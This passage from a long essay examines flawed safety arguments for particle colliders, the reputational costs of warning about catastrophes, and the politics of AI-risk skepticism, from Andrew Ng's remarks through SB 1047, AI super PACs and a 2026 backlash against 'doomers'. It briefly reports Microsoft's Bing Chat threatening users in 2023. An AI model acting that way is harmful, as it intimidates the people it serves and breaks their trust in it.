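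The first half is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, times the chance that it is sound. The second half is the same calculation for a flawed argument. Suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

Including the chance that the experts made a mistake raises the risk from the figure they reported, about 1 in a billion, to about 1 in a million.

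A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, so its 1954 test produced an explosion of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

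The strangelet argument by Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, more than a million times the yearly risk it allows. For the same reason, extremely small risk estimates add little reassurance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance that he had made a mistake.

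In 2005, after the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. The reviewers had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be left to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

### What a flaw would mean

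A flaw in a safety argument does not make disaster likely. If an engineer makes a mistake in proving that a bridge is safe, the bridge may still be safe. Similarly, Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that the assumptions that would undermine the limits from cosmic rays would not make the collider any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet.

In the formula, this is a claim about P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues used 1 in 1,000 only as an illustration. If the figure is 1 in a billion, the total risk is at most 1 in a billion, however likely the argument is to be flawed.

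Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows this figure, so anyone who says it is tiny needs to give a reason. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and its safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With a population of 6.5 billion, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed would still have to be below about 0.15 percent. They think it unwise to assume it is that low without further argument.

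Physicists can argue that a disaster would be unlikely even if a safety report were flawed, since most possible flaws have nothing to do with whether dangerous strangelets exist. Having several separate arguments also helps, because a disaster would require all of them to fail. Ord and colleagues praise a study of black holes for taking this approach. The study argued first that black holes would evaporate, then that any that did not would keep an electric charge, and finally that neutral ones, if dangerous, would already have destroyed white dwarfs.

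But arguments that share assumptions can fail together. Calogero gives the example of a box with one black ball and one white ball. In theory the chance of drawing the black ball is one half, and past draws also suggest one half, but it would be wrong to multiply the two to get one quarter. He says that an eminent colleague wanted to combine the arguments about strangelets in much this way.

The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust a figure like 1 in a billion, but it doesn't give us much reason to fear colliders.

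### Interested people who were right

The fact that both colliders have run without destroying the Earth is weak evidence that they were safe, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave. Measurements from Brookhaven are better evidence. They matched a simple theory of how such collisions produce particles, and Ellis and colleagues used them to show that the LHC would be even less likely than Brookhaven to make strangelets.

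The physicists' interest in their experiments may have affected how they described the risk, in phrases such as "no chance" and "a comfortable margin of error". Nobody has shown that it led them to the wrong conclusion. Some of those who found weaknesses in the safety case also had ties to the field. Dar and colleagues worked at a laboratory planning a similar experiment, and Kent thanks CERN for helping to fund his critique. An interest is a good reason to check a claim, as Kent did, but it does not prove the claim false, and anyone who rejected the safety reports because physicists wanted to use their colliders would have reached the wrong answer.

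### Warnings that scientists keep to themselves

Scientists also have reputations to protect, which can discourage them from giving a warning at all. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) describes a "reputation trap", a subject with such a bad name that anyone who takes it seriously gets a bad name too. He and his co-founders wanted their center at Cambridge to counter this by lending the university's good name to the study of dangers that other scientists considered slightly disreputable. A scientist who warns of an unfamiliar danger risks looking like both a doomsayer and a crank. This matters most when the possible loss is so large that, by Price's "big bang, low bar" principle, even a warning that is unlikely to be right deserves a hearing.

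Price's main example is cold fusion. An editor wanted to include his article about it in an anthology of Australian science writing, but a physicist on the committee vetoed it. The trap can also make a field worse. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) quotes the physicist David Goodstein, who observed in 1994 that journals almost never published papers on cold fusion. Its researchers felt under siege and hardly criticized one another, which allowed crackpots to flourish. Messinger and colleagues disclose that some of them work in the field, which has recently received government money in the United States and Europe.

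Price's own experience shows why other scientists kept their distance. In 2015 he wrote that fraud or error looked less and less likely in the case of Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor. Two years later, after a legal dispute between Rossi and his backers and an unconvincing demonstration in Stockholm, Price had lost most of his confidence in Rossi, and scientists who had ignored Rossi had saved some time.

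Price also wants scientists to stop using words such as "crackpot" and "pseudoscience", because they insult a person while appearing to describe the evidence. The word "scaremonger" has much the same effect.

The dispute over colliders offers scientists some reasons to keep quiet about possible catastrophes. Wilczek mentioned a remote possibility in a letter and set off headlines around the world. Calogero discussed his paper with several colleagues but named only Kent, in case anyone thought the others agreed with him. However, nobody can count the warnings that scientists have withheld, and some scientists become famous by giving warnings.

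## Skepticism about AI risk from 2015 to California's SB 1047

By 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had publicly warned that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) could be dangerous. The best-known early dismissals of AI risk were replies to their warnings.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *The case against killer robots*, an early 2015 interview with Splinter, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted one day, he said, but nobody could usefully work on that yet. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng was still making the comparison a year later.

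Ng thought dangerous AI might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, and that other work should come first. This makes sense only if the danger is distant and early work on it is useless. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) replies that learning to make such AI safe may take longer than building it. Stuart Russell has compared neglecting safety work to planning to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there.

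Ng's career depended on AI, so he had an interest in reassuring people. But in 2015 and 2016 he also warned that AI would take people's jobs, which someone trying mainly to protect AI's image would probably have left out.

Journalists often quoted Ng as though he spoke for his whole field. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* criticized articles for repeatedly citing the same few skeptics, such as Ng and Yann LeCun, when other leading researchers had warned of the danger from the beginning.

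### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used to give an annual prize for opposing technology, named after the Luddites, English workers who smashed textile machines in the early 19th century. ITIF (2015) nominated ten "innovation killers" for the 2015 prize, including states that banned red light cameras and a group that opposed genetically modified food. ITIF (2016) announced that "alarmists" about AI had won with 27 percent of the public vote. *Nature*'s editors objected to the award's mockery of Musk and Hawking.

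ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither man was really a Luddite, but said that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" frightened the public and policymakers. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that the campaign against AI could "dry up funding for AI research", apart from research on controlling it. Atkinson was objecting to the effects of the warnings, but accurate warnings could discourage investment just as much. Investment in AI has since grown enormously, contrary to his forecast. At the time, Musk had just helped found OpenAI, whose backers had pledged $1 billion for AI research.

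Technology companies helped fund ITIF. In 2017 Gizmodo went through tax forms, mostly for 2011 to 2014, and found that four trade groups had given ITIF about $828,000. One of the groups represented companies including Amazon and Facebook. Averaged over four years, that total is about 6 percent of ITIF's 2015 revenue of $3.4 million. Google, Cisco and IBM had also given money directly, but ITIF did not have to disclose how much.

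ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* goes further and says that a handful of technology companies supplied most of the funding, but gives no source. ITIF told Gizmodo that donors had no influence over its work and that none provided more than a single-digit percentage of its budget. If so, supplying half the budget would have taken at least six donors.

The donors may simply have liked ITIF's existing views. It opposed restrictions on many technologies, and its other nominees had little to do with AI. As of 2026, ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but also Anthropic, an AI company that often warns about AI, and SpaceX, which Musk runs. Companies evidently give to ITIF without agreeing with everything it says.

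### Baum's forecast

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute considered whether companies might use the tobacco strategy against warnings about superintelligence. He took no position on whether the warnings were right.

Baum found little politicized skepticism about AI at the time. Nobody was running advertising campaigns, and personal attacks were rare. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had published a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about the danger, to Donald Trump, but he apologized for it. A survey of 45 projects trying to build AI with general abilities had found only two that dismissed concerns about the risk.

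Baum did see some early signs. AI researchers had made grand predictions before, and their field had suffered when these failed. For example, the British government severely cut its AI funding after a critical report in 1973. Some researchers may have disliked talk of superintelligence because they feared another collapse, though Baum thought this motive had weakened by 2018, when AI researchers had no trouble finding work. Executives such as Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had also expressed skepticism, but Baum thought theories about Zuckerberg's motives might be just conjecture.

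Baum expected this to change if profits were at stake. Companies usually campaign against evidence of a danger only when regulation threatens their income, and in 2018 nobody knew how profitable general AI would be. If it became profitable, its owners would have as much money to spend on a campaign as the tobacco and oil companies had. A company's researchers might take the danger seriously while its publicists denied it, as happened at ExxonMobil.

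He also thought such a campaign would work unusually well, for four reasons:

- Many of the people who know most about AI earn their living by building it. Baum compares this to leaving research on lung cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.
- Companies would have plenty of sincere skeptics to quote, many of whom had no ties to industry.
- The uncertainty would be hard to resolve. Much of the basic physics of global warming can be checked in a laboratory, but nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists.
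- Some of the companies own the search engines and social networks through which people get their news.

The first reason also applies to warnings about AI, which are especially convincing when they come from people who build it. In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies said in an open letter that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight.

### Doubts about the technology

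Many skeptics had technical reasons for doubt. In 2009, when companies had much less money at stake in AI, a panel convened by the main association of AI researchers was already skeptical that AI would rapidly improve itself or that people would lose control of it.

Ng's best evidence was machine translation. Programs had processed far more Chinese and English text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated worse than people. He concluded that AI would need very different algorithms to reach human level. He was partly right, because the design behind today's language models, the transformer, appeared only in 2017. But he had expected the wait to be very long. AI systems now translate fluently, write software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. They have kept improving even though they still need much more text than a person does.

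In 2023, people worried that this progress would soon stop. Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned that AI companies might run out of high-quality text and affordable computing power, and that further gains might require breakthroughs. Companies found new methods, such as training models to reason through problems step by step, and progress continued.

Other doubts have lasted better. Etzioni argued that superintelligence was unlikely within 25 years. Well over a decade of that period remains, though his forecast looks much less likely to hold than it did. The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought that machines might surpass human intelligence but not by a huge margin, and nobody yet knows whether he was right. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI, argued that its developers would have good opportunities to check that it had acceptable values. Researchers can now try this on real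 systems, but their methods are still unreliable.

The philosopher John Searle, responding to Bostrom's book, argued that a machine without consciousness could not decide to attack anyone. Whether machines can be conscious is still unsettled despite advances in AI, but Bostrom had already argued that the danger does not depend on consciousness. A chess program can beat a person without wanting anything, and a program that breaks into a power grid would do the same damage whether or not it was conscious.

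Yampolskiy treats doubts about future AI as legitimate skepticism in some places and compares them to climate denial in others. He defines skeptics as people who question the consensus of the AI safety community. But that community attracts people who are already worried, so its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists. Three years earlier, Baum wrote that there was no scientific consensus about superintelligence. Yampolskiy does show that some skeptics were rude, listing ones who called their opponents "AI weenies" and "fearmongers".

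### What SB 1047 required

By 2024 AI companies had a great deal of money at stake, and a California bill, SB 1047, gave them a reason to spend some of it on politics. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill that February. The final version, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million on further training of such a model, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations.

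Before training a model of this size, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety plan that included tests. The developer would have had to publish the plan, with any secrets removed, and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general and protected employees who reported dangers.

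The strictest rule barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a comparable disaster. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model committed with little human supervision, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

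Wiener argued that the bill merely wrote into law promises the large companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. But this could expose companies to lawsuits for breaking promises they could otherwise quietly drop.

### Who took sides

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who by then owned a competing AI company, supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of which were lobbying against it.

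The California Chamber of Commerce was among the trade groups that opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. Critics pointed out that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had a stake in a startup that sold AI safety services and might profit from the bill. He gave up the stake.

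Scientists were divided too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, supported the bill. Ng, LeCun and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. LeCun worked for Meta, and Li had recently co-founded a startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz.

This fits Baum's forecast that companies would fight once profits were at stake. But lobbying against a bill differs from spreading doubt about a danger. Many opponents of SB 1047 argued mainly about its cost and wording, and someone who believed that AI might kill everyone could share those objections.

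### Jail, kill switches and startups

Y Combinator told its startups and legislators that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how someone might misuse their software. The claim had a small basis in fact, because earlier versions of the bill required developers to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying. But perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. In August Wiener replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones, so the final bill let the attorney general sue companies but carried no jail time.

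Opponents also said the bill would require a kill switch in open models, which anyone can download and run. The Assembly committee denied this in June, saying developers only had to be able to shut down models they controlled. However, its summary of the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping "a covered model", without specifying whose. The critics had found a real ambiguity, which the legislature fixed by adding the words "controlled by a developer" to the final text.

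The committee also insisted that the bill did not create a licensing system. That was not entirely accurate for the June version, which would have required companies, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a large model. The final version required yearly audits instead.

The claim that the bill would crush small startups was weaker. A model trained from scratch was covered only if the computing cost more than $100 million. The June version did set a lower limit for companies that further trained an existing model, and defined it only as a number of calculations. That many calculations would have cost about $30 million at the price implied by the main threshold, but computing gets cheaper every year. The final version added a $10 million minimum, which kept the limit from reaching smaller companies as prices fell.

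### The polls and the veto

Supporters and opponents of the bill could each cite favorable polling. In late August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that 70 percent of Californians supported the bill and 13 percent opposed it. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, 28 percent were in favor and 46 percent against.

Much of the difference comes from how the questions were worded. The institute told respondents about safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, but not about their cost. The Chamber told them that the bill might make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. The June version capped the fine for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. A company fined $10 million for a first violation would therefore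 have spent at least $100 million on its model, so it would be unlikely to be a small startup. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so neither poll is good evidence of settled opinion.

The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied whether or not a company was using its model for something risky.

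Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not call the danger imaginary. His main complaint was that the bill covered too little, which was almost the opposite of the industry's complaint. Nobody outside his office knows how much the industry's lobbying influenced him. But he also wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", which had become a common argument against the bill.

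### Calls for more evidence

Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, and several colleagues had written to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) sets a passage from that letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco and a 1990 article about climate change by S. Fred Singer. The paper invites readers to guess which is which, and this is surprisingly hard.

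The exercise is a little unfair because Casper and colleagues chose two cases in which the doubters turned out to be wrong. All three passages ask for more evidence before the government acts, which is sometimes good advice. In October 1976, waiting would have spared Americans an unnecessary swine flu vaccination campaign.

Advocates of evidence-based AI policy make several arguments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, say that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wants regulators to wait until they understand the marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with other computer systems. SB 1047 partly met this demand by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

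*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by 17 researchers including Narayanan, Li and Dawn Song, argued that the more a policy commits a government to, the better the evidence for it should be. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the other four had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. The group later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

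They should have disclosed these ties, since readers of an article that advises governments on regulation ought to know who might gain from it. But Casper and colleagues reported no undisclosed company ties for the other 12, who signed the same article. Casper and colleagues have interests of their own, since they study how outsiders can audit AI systems and want governments to require such audits.

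Their best argument is that companies control much of the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies to be careful about describing dangers in writing, because the documents may turn up in court. If governments wait for evidence before they make rules, companies can delay the rules by not collecting evidence or by keeping it to themselves. Ethyl benefited in much the same way from Kehoe's demand for proof that leaded gasoline was harmful.

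Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what a company may do with its AI, and process rules, which govern how it does its work, for example by requiring it to test models and report accidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce evidence and usually cost much less. This is close to Price's view that a danger can be worth investigating before it is worth acting on.

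Most of SB 1047 consisted of process rules, such as requirements for safety plans, audits and incident reports. The main exception was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Lofgren's objection is a reasonable argument against the ban, but a much weaker one against the rest of the bill, which would have helped to supply the evidence she said was missing. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which does not include the ban. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

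## The campaign against AI doomers in 2025 and 2026

The fight over SB 1047 concerned one bill in one state, but in August 2025 investors and executives in the AI industry started a national effort by founding Leading the Future, a super PAC. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future opposes state AI laws and favors a single set of light federal rules passed by Congress. Baum had forecast that companies would do roughly this once regulation threatened their profits.

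By 2025, "doomer" was a usually dismissive name for someone who warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. The industry's election ads rarely mentioned doomers, or even AI. People mocked doomers mainly on social media, where it is much harder to find out who is paying.

### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, according to the Bellingcat investigation *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The Brockmans gave about $25 million. The Los Angeles Times links the other $100 million to Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

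OpenAI says that it has no affiliation with Leading the Future and has never funded it, and that the Brockmans gave their own money. *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, an Obsolete article critical of the company, gives reasons to doubt that the two are separate. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the group, though he says he is not involved in running it. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" when describing what Leading the Future wants. If he is right, OpenAI gets some of the group's influence without having to answer for its ads.

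The group copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for the Intercept, Sledge (2026) describes the method as raising a huge sum, using it to punish politicians who favor regulation, and giving money to friendly ones in both parties. In 2024 the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. A defeat like that can frighten legislators whom the ads never target, so an industry may not need to win many races or change the public's mind about its product.

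### Public First and Anthropic

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stricter rules. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the network another $1 million himself.

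Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit must not spend its gifts on elections, Sledge reports. The nonprofit can still spend Anthropic's money on its other work and everyone else's money on elections, which weakens the restriction. It also doesn't have to name its donors, so its funding is harder to trace than the Brockmans' gifts. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* points out that Public First described its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

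So both networks depend on people with a large stake in AI. They disagree about regulation, and neither wants the technology to go away.

### Ads that leave out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. In Utah, a group funded by Leading the Future praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", President Donald Trump's movement. In Texas, another group with the same funder called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also supported or criticized Trump depending on whose votes they wanted.

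The committees' names don't help voters either. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least seven congressional candidates in Texas who had together received more than $2.8 million in support from AI-linked super PACs with names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC. The ad for Gober came closest to the subject when it mentioned "promoting American technology investment" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

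This differs from the tobacco strategy. Cigarette companies and Mobil bought advertisements that disputed the science, and these worked only if they made readers less worried. An ad that calls someone a MAGA warrior can help elect an ally of the industry without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

### Alex Bores

The main exception was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. In November 2025 Leading the Future made him its first target. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, writes that Bores was far from being the front-runner and that the attack helped his campaign.

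The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42 percent, that Sledge found went toward supporting or opposing Bores. The ads against him attacked his former job at the data company Palantir and the support he had once received from Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, but did not call him a doomer. One included the question, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Even the industry's side evidently thought it wiser to assume that voters wanted AI made safe. Public First said in its ads that Bores had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be".

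Bores lost the June primary to a fellow Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by about 35 percent to 39 percent. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against him, while groups that favor AI safety rules had spent well over twice as much for him. Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who put at least $10 million into the race. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either AI company.

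The AI safety groups spent more than Leading the Future, but their candidate lost to someone who had been the favorite. The result is therefore poor evidence that Leading the Future's ads decided the race. But a legislator in another state may notice only that a politician who wrote an AI law faced $8 million in attack ads and then lost.

### Memes and paid messages

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. It says it has signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on sign-up ads, a little over a dollar per supporter. People who clicked may well have agreed with the ads' call to help America "beat China", but such a list is weak evidence of how many others agree.

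The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of another Build American AI campaign when a marketing agency offered her money to take part. The agency was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans' safety. That progress may be a real danger, but Build American AI was paying people to spread alarm about Chinese AI while its allies complained that others were spreading alarm about AI in general.

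Lorenz later wrote *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* with Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors the AI industry. It connects Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. The first, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers in July 2025. It posted ordinary jokes until October, around the time the nonprofit began campaigning in public, and then began posting constantly about AI. The second account, "Jonathan Doomer", started posting about AI on the same day, and the two argued with each other. Jonathan Doomer said he had quit his job to warn people about the technology.

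One of Jonathan Doomer's posts showed an assault rifle beside the words "we don't call 911". It appeared two weeks before an attack on property belonging to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Obsolete. People associated with the super PAC blamed that attack on inflammatory language about AI. If the same people ran both accounts, they invented an extremist to ridicule, and anyone who believed he was real would have thought worse of people who warn about AI.

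The matching dates are suspicious but not enough to prove a link. OpenAI has denied funding or supporting Build American AI. Johnston had earlier caught a Build American AI contractor using AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the fake journalists without its knowledge and that it had ended its relationship with the vendor. That reply did not concern the two meme accounts.

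Johnston's organization also publishes Model Republic. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that someone has probably paid more than 80 influencers to share articles that mostly favor the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Few of the posts disclosed that they were sponsored, but one named Build American AI as its sponsor.

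The other side faces a similar accusation. In The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I’m an AI Zealot*, an openly partisan blogger who favors the industry says a small network of activists in San Francisco conceived and funded Humans First, a supposedly grassroots conservative group that protests against data centers. The activists belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported work on AI risk. The blogger grants that much conservative skepticism about AI is genuine.

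### September 2026

The dispute had mostly interested people who follow technology or politics until September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had 173 million views by late September.

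Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Such estimates were common among AI researchers, but millions of people were hearing them for the first time.

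On September 10 reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He worried instead that the United States might lose its lead over China, which he put at about a year.

Amodei then published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Three heads of AI companies were now asking for some restraint on their own industry, which made it harder to describe the dispute as one between companies and their critics.

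David Sacks, a podcast host and AI adviser to Trump, had already described the warnings as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. After Coxon's post, he and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the coming elections and competition from freely available AI models, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026).

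In a series of posts on September 14, Trump called the warnings a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy". He grouped them with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

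Huang was more careful. He said Coxon had shown "great courage" and that companies should take such warnings seriously, and pause if they felt they were losing control. But he rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science" (Scribner, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, 2026). A few days later he went further, calling such predictions irresponsible and putting the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0 percent (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026).

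Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models, so it would lose a great deal of money in a slowdown. The week before, Huang had suggested that alarm about AI and computer security was good for the security business: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem". By the same reasoning, Nvidia's chip sales are a reason to doubt his reassurances.

### Who spread the backlash

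In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) investigated whether the attacks on doomers were spontaneous. He used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more frequent after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future or similar groups.

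The sudden rise is weak evidence of coordination, since a post with 173 million views would have drawn a burst of angry replies anyway. Johnston also searched for accounts attacking AI safety, so his data can't show how they compare with everyone else discussing it. But he did show that people with a stake in the outcome supplied a good part of the criticism. He also found critics with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who dismissed the fears as company hype. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are working hard to publicize the danger, and that they deserve skepticism too.

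### The case for ignoring the doomers

Most of the campaign concerned the motives of the people giving warnings. Some of those who dismissed the warnings also made arguments about AI and how to govern it.

Huang's claim that the predictions have no basis in science resembles the objection that nobody can calculate the probability of an event without past cases to count. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 10 percent as a measurement, but it applies equally to 0 percent, which is a much more confident estimate. John Marburger had said there was "no chance" of a disaster at Brookhaven, and physicists could at least support him with evidence from billions of years of natural collisions, but nobody has a comparable record for machines more intelligent than people.

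Huang and Hubinger also gave figures for different periods. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over ten years would be about 1 percent a year, or roughly 4 percent by the end of 2030. Someone who expected the most dangerous systems to arrive later would give a lower figure for 2030. Huang could therefore be nearly right about 2030 and still be wrong to dismiss Hubinger's warning.

The argument about China is stronger. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the same dangerous technology may arrive a little later, in the hands of a government that Americans trust less. DuPont and its allies made a similar point in 1986, when they accepted international limits on CFCs but resisted rules that would bind only American firms. A treaty addressed that concern. An AI treaty would be harder to negotiate, because AI is worth far more than CFCs were and compliance might be harder to verify.

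However, this is an argument against one side slowing down alone. It gives no reason to think the danger is small, and it is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax. If the warnings are correct, a close race increases the danger, because each side has less time to test what it builds.

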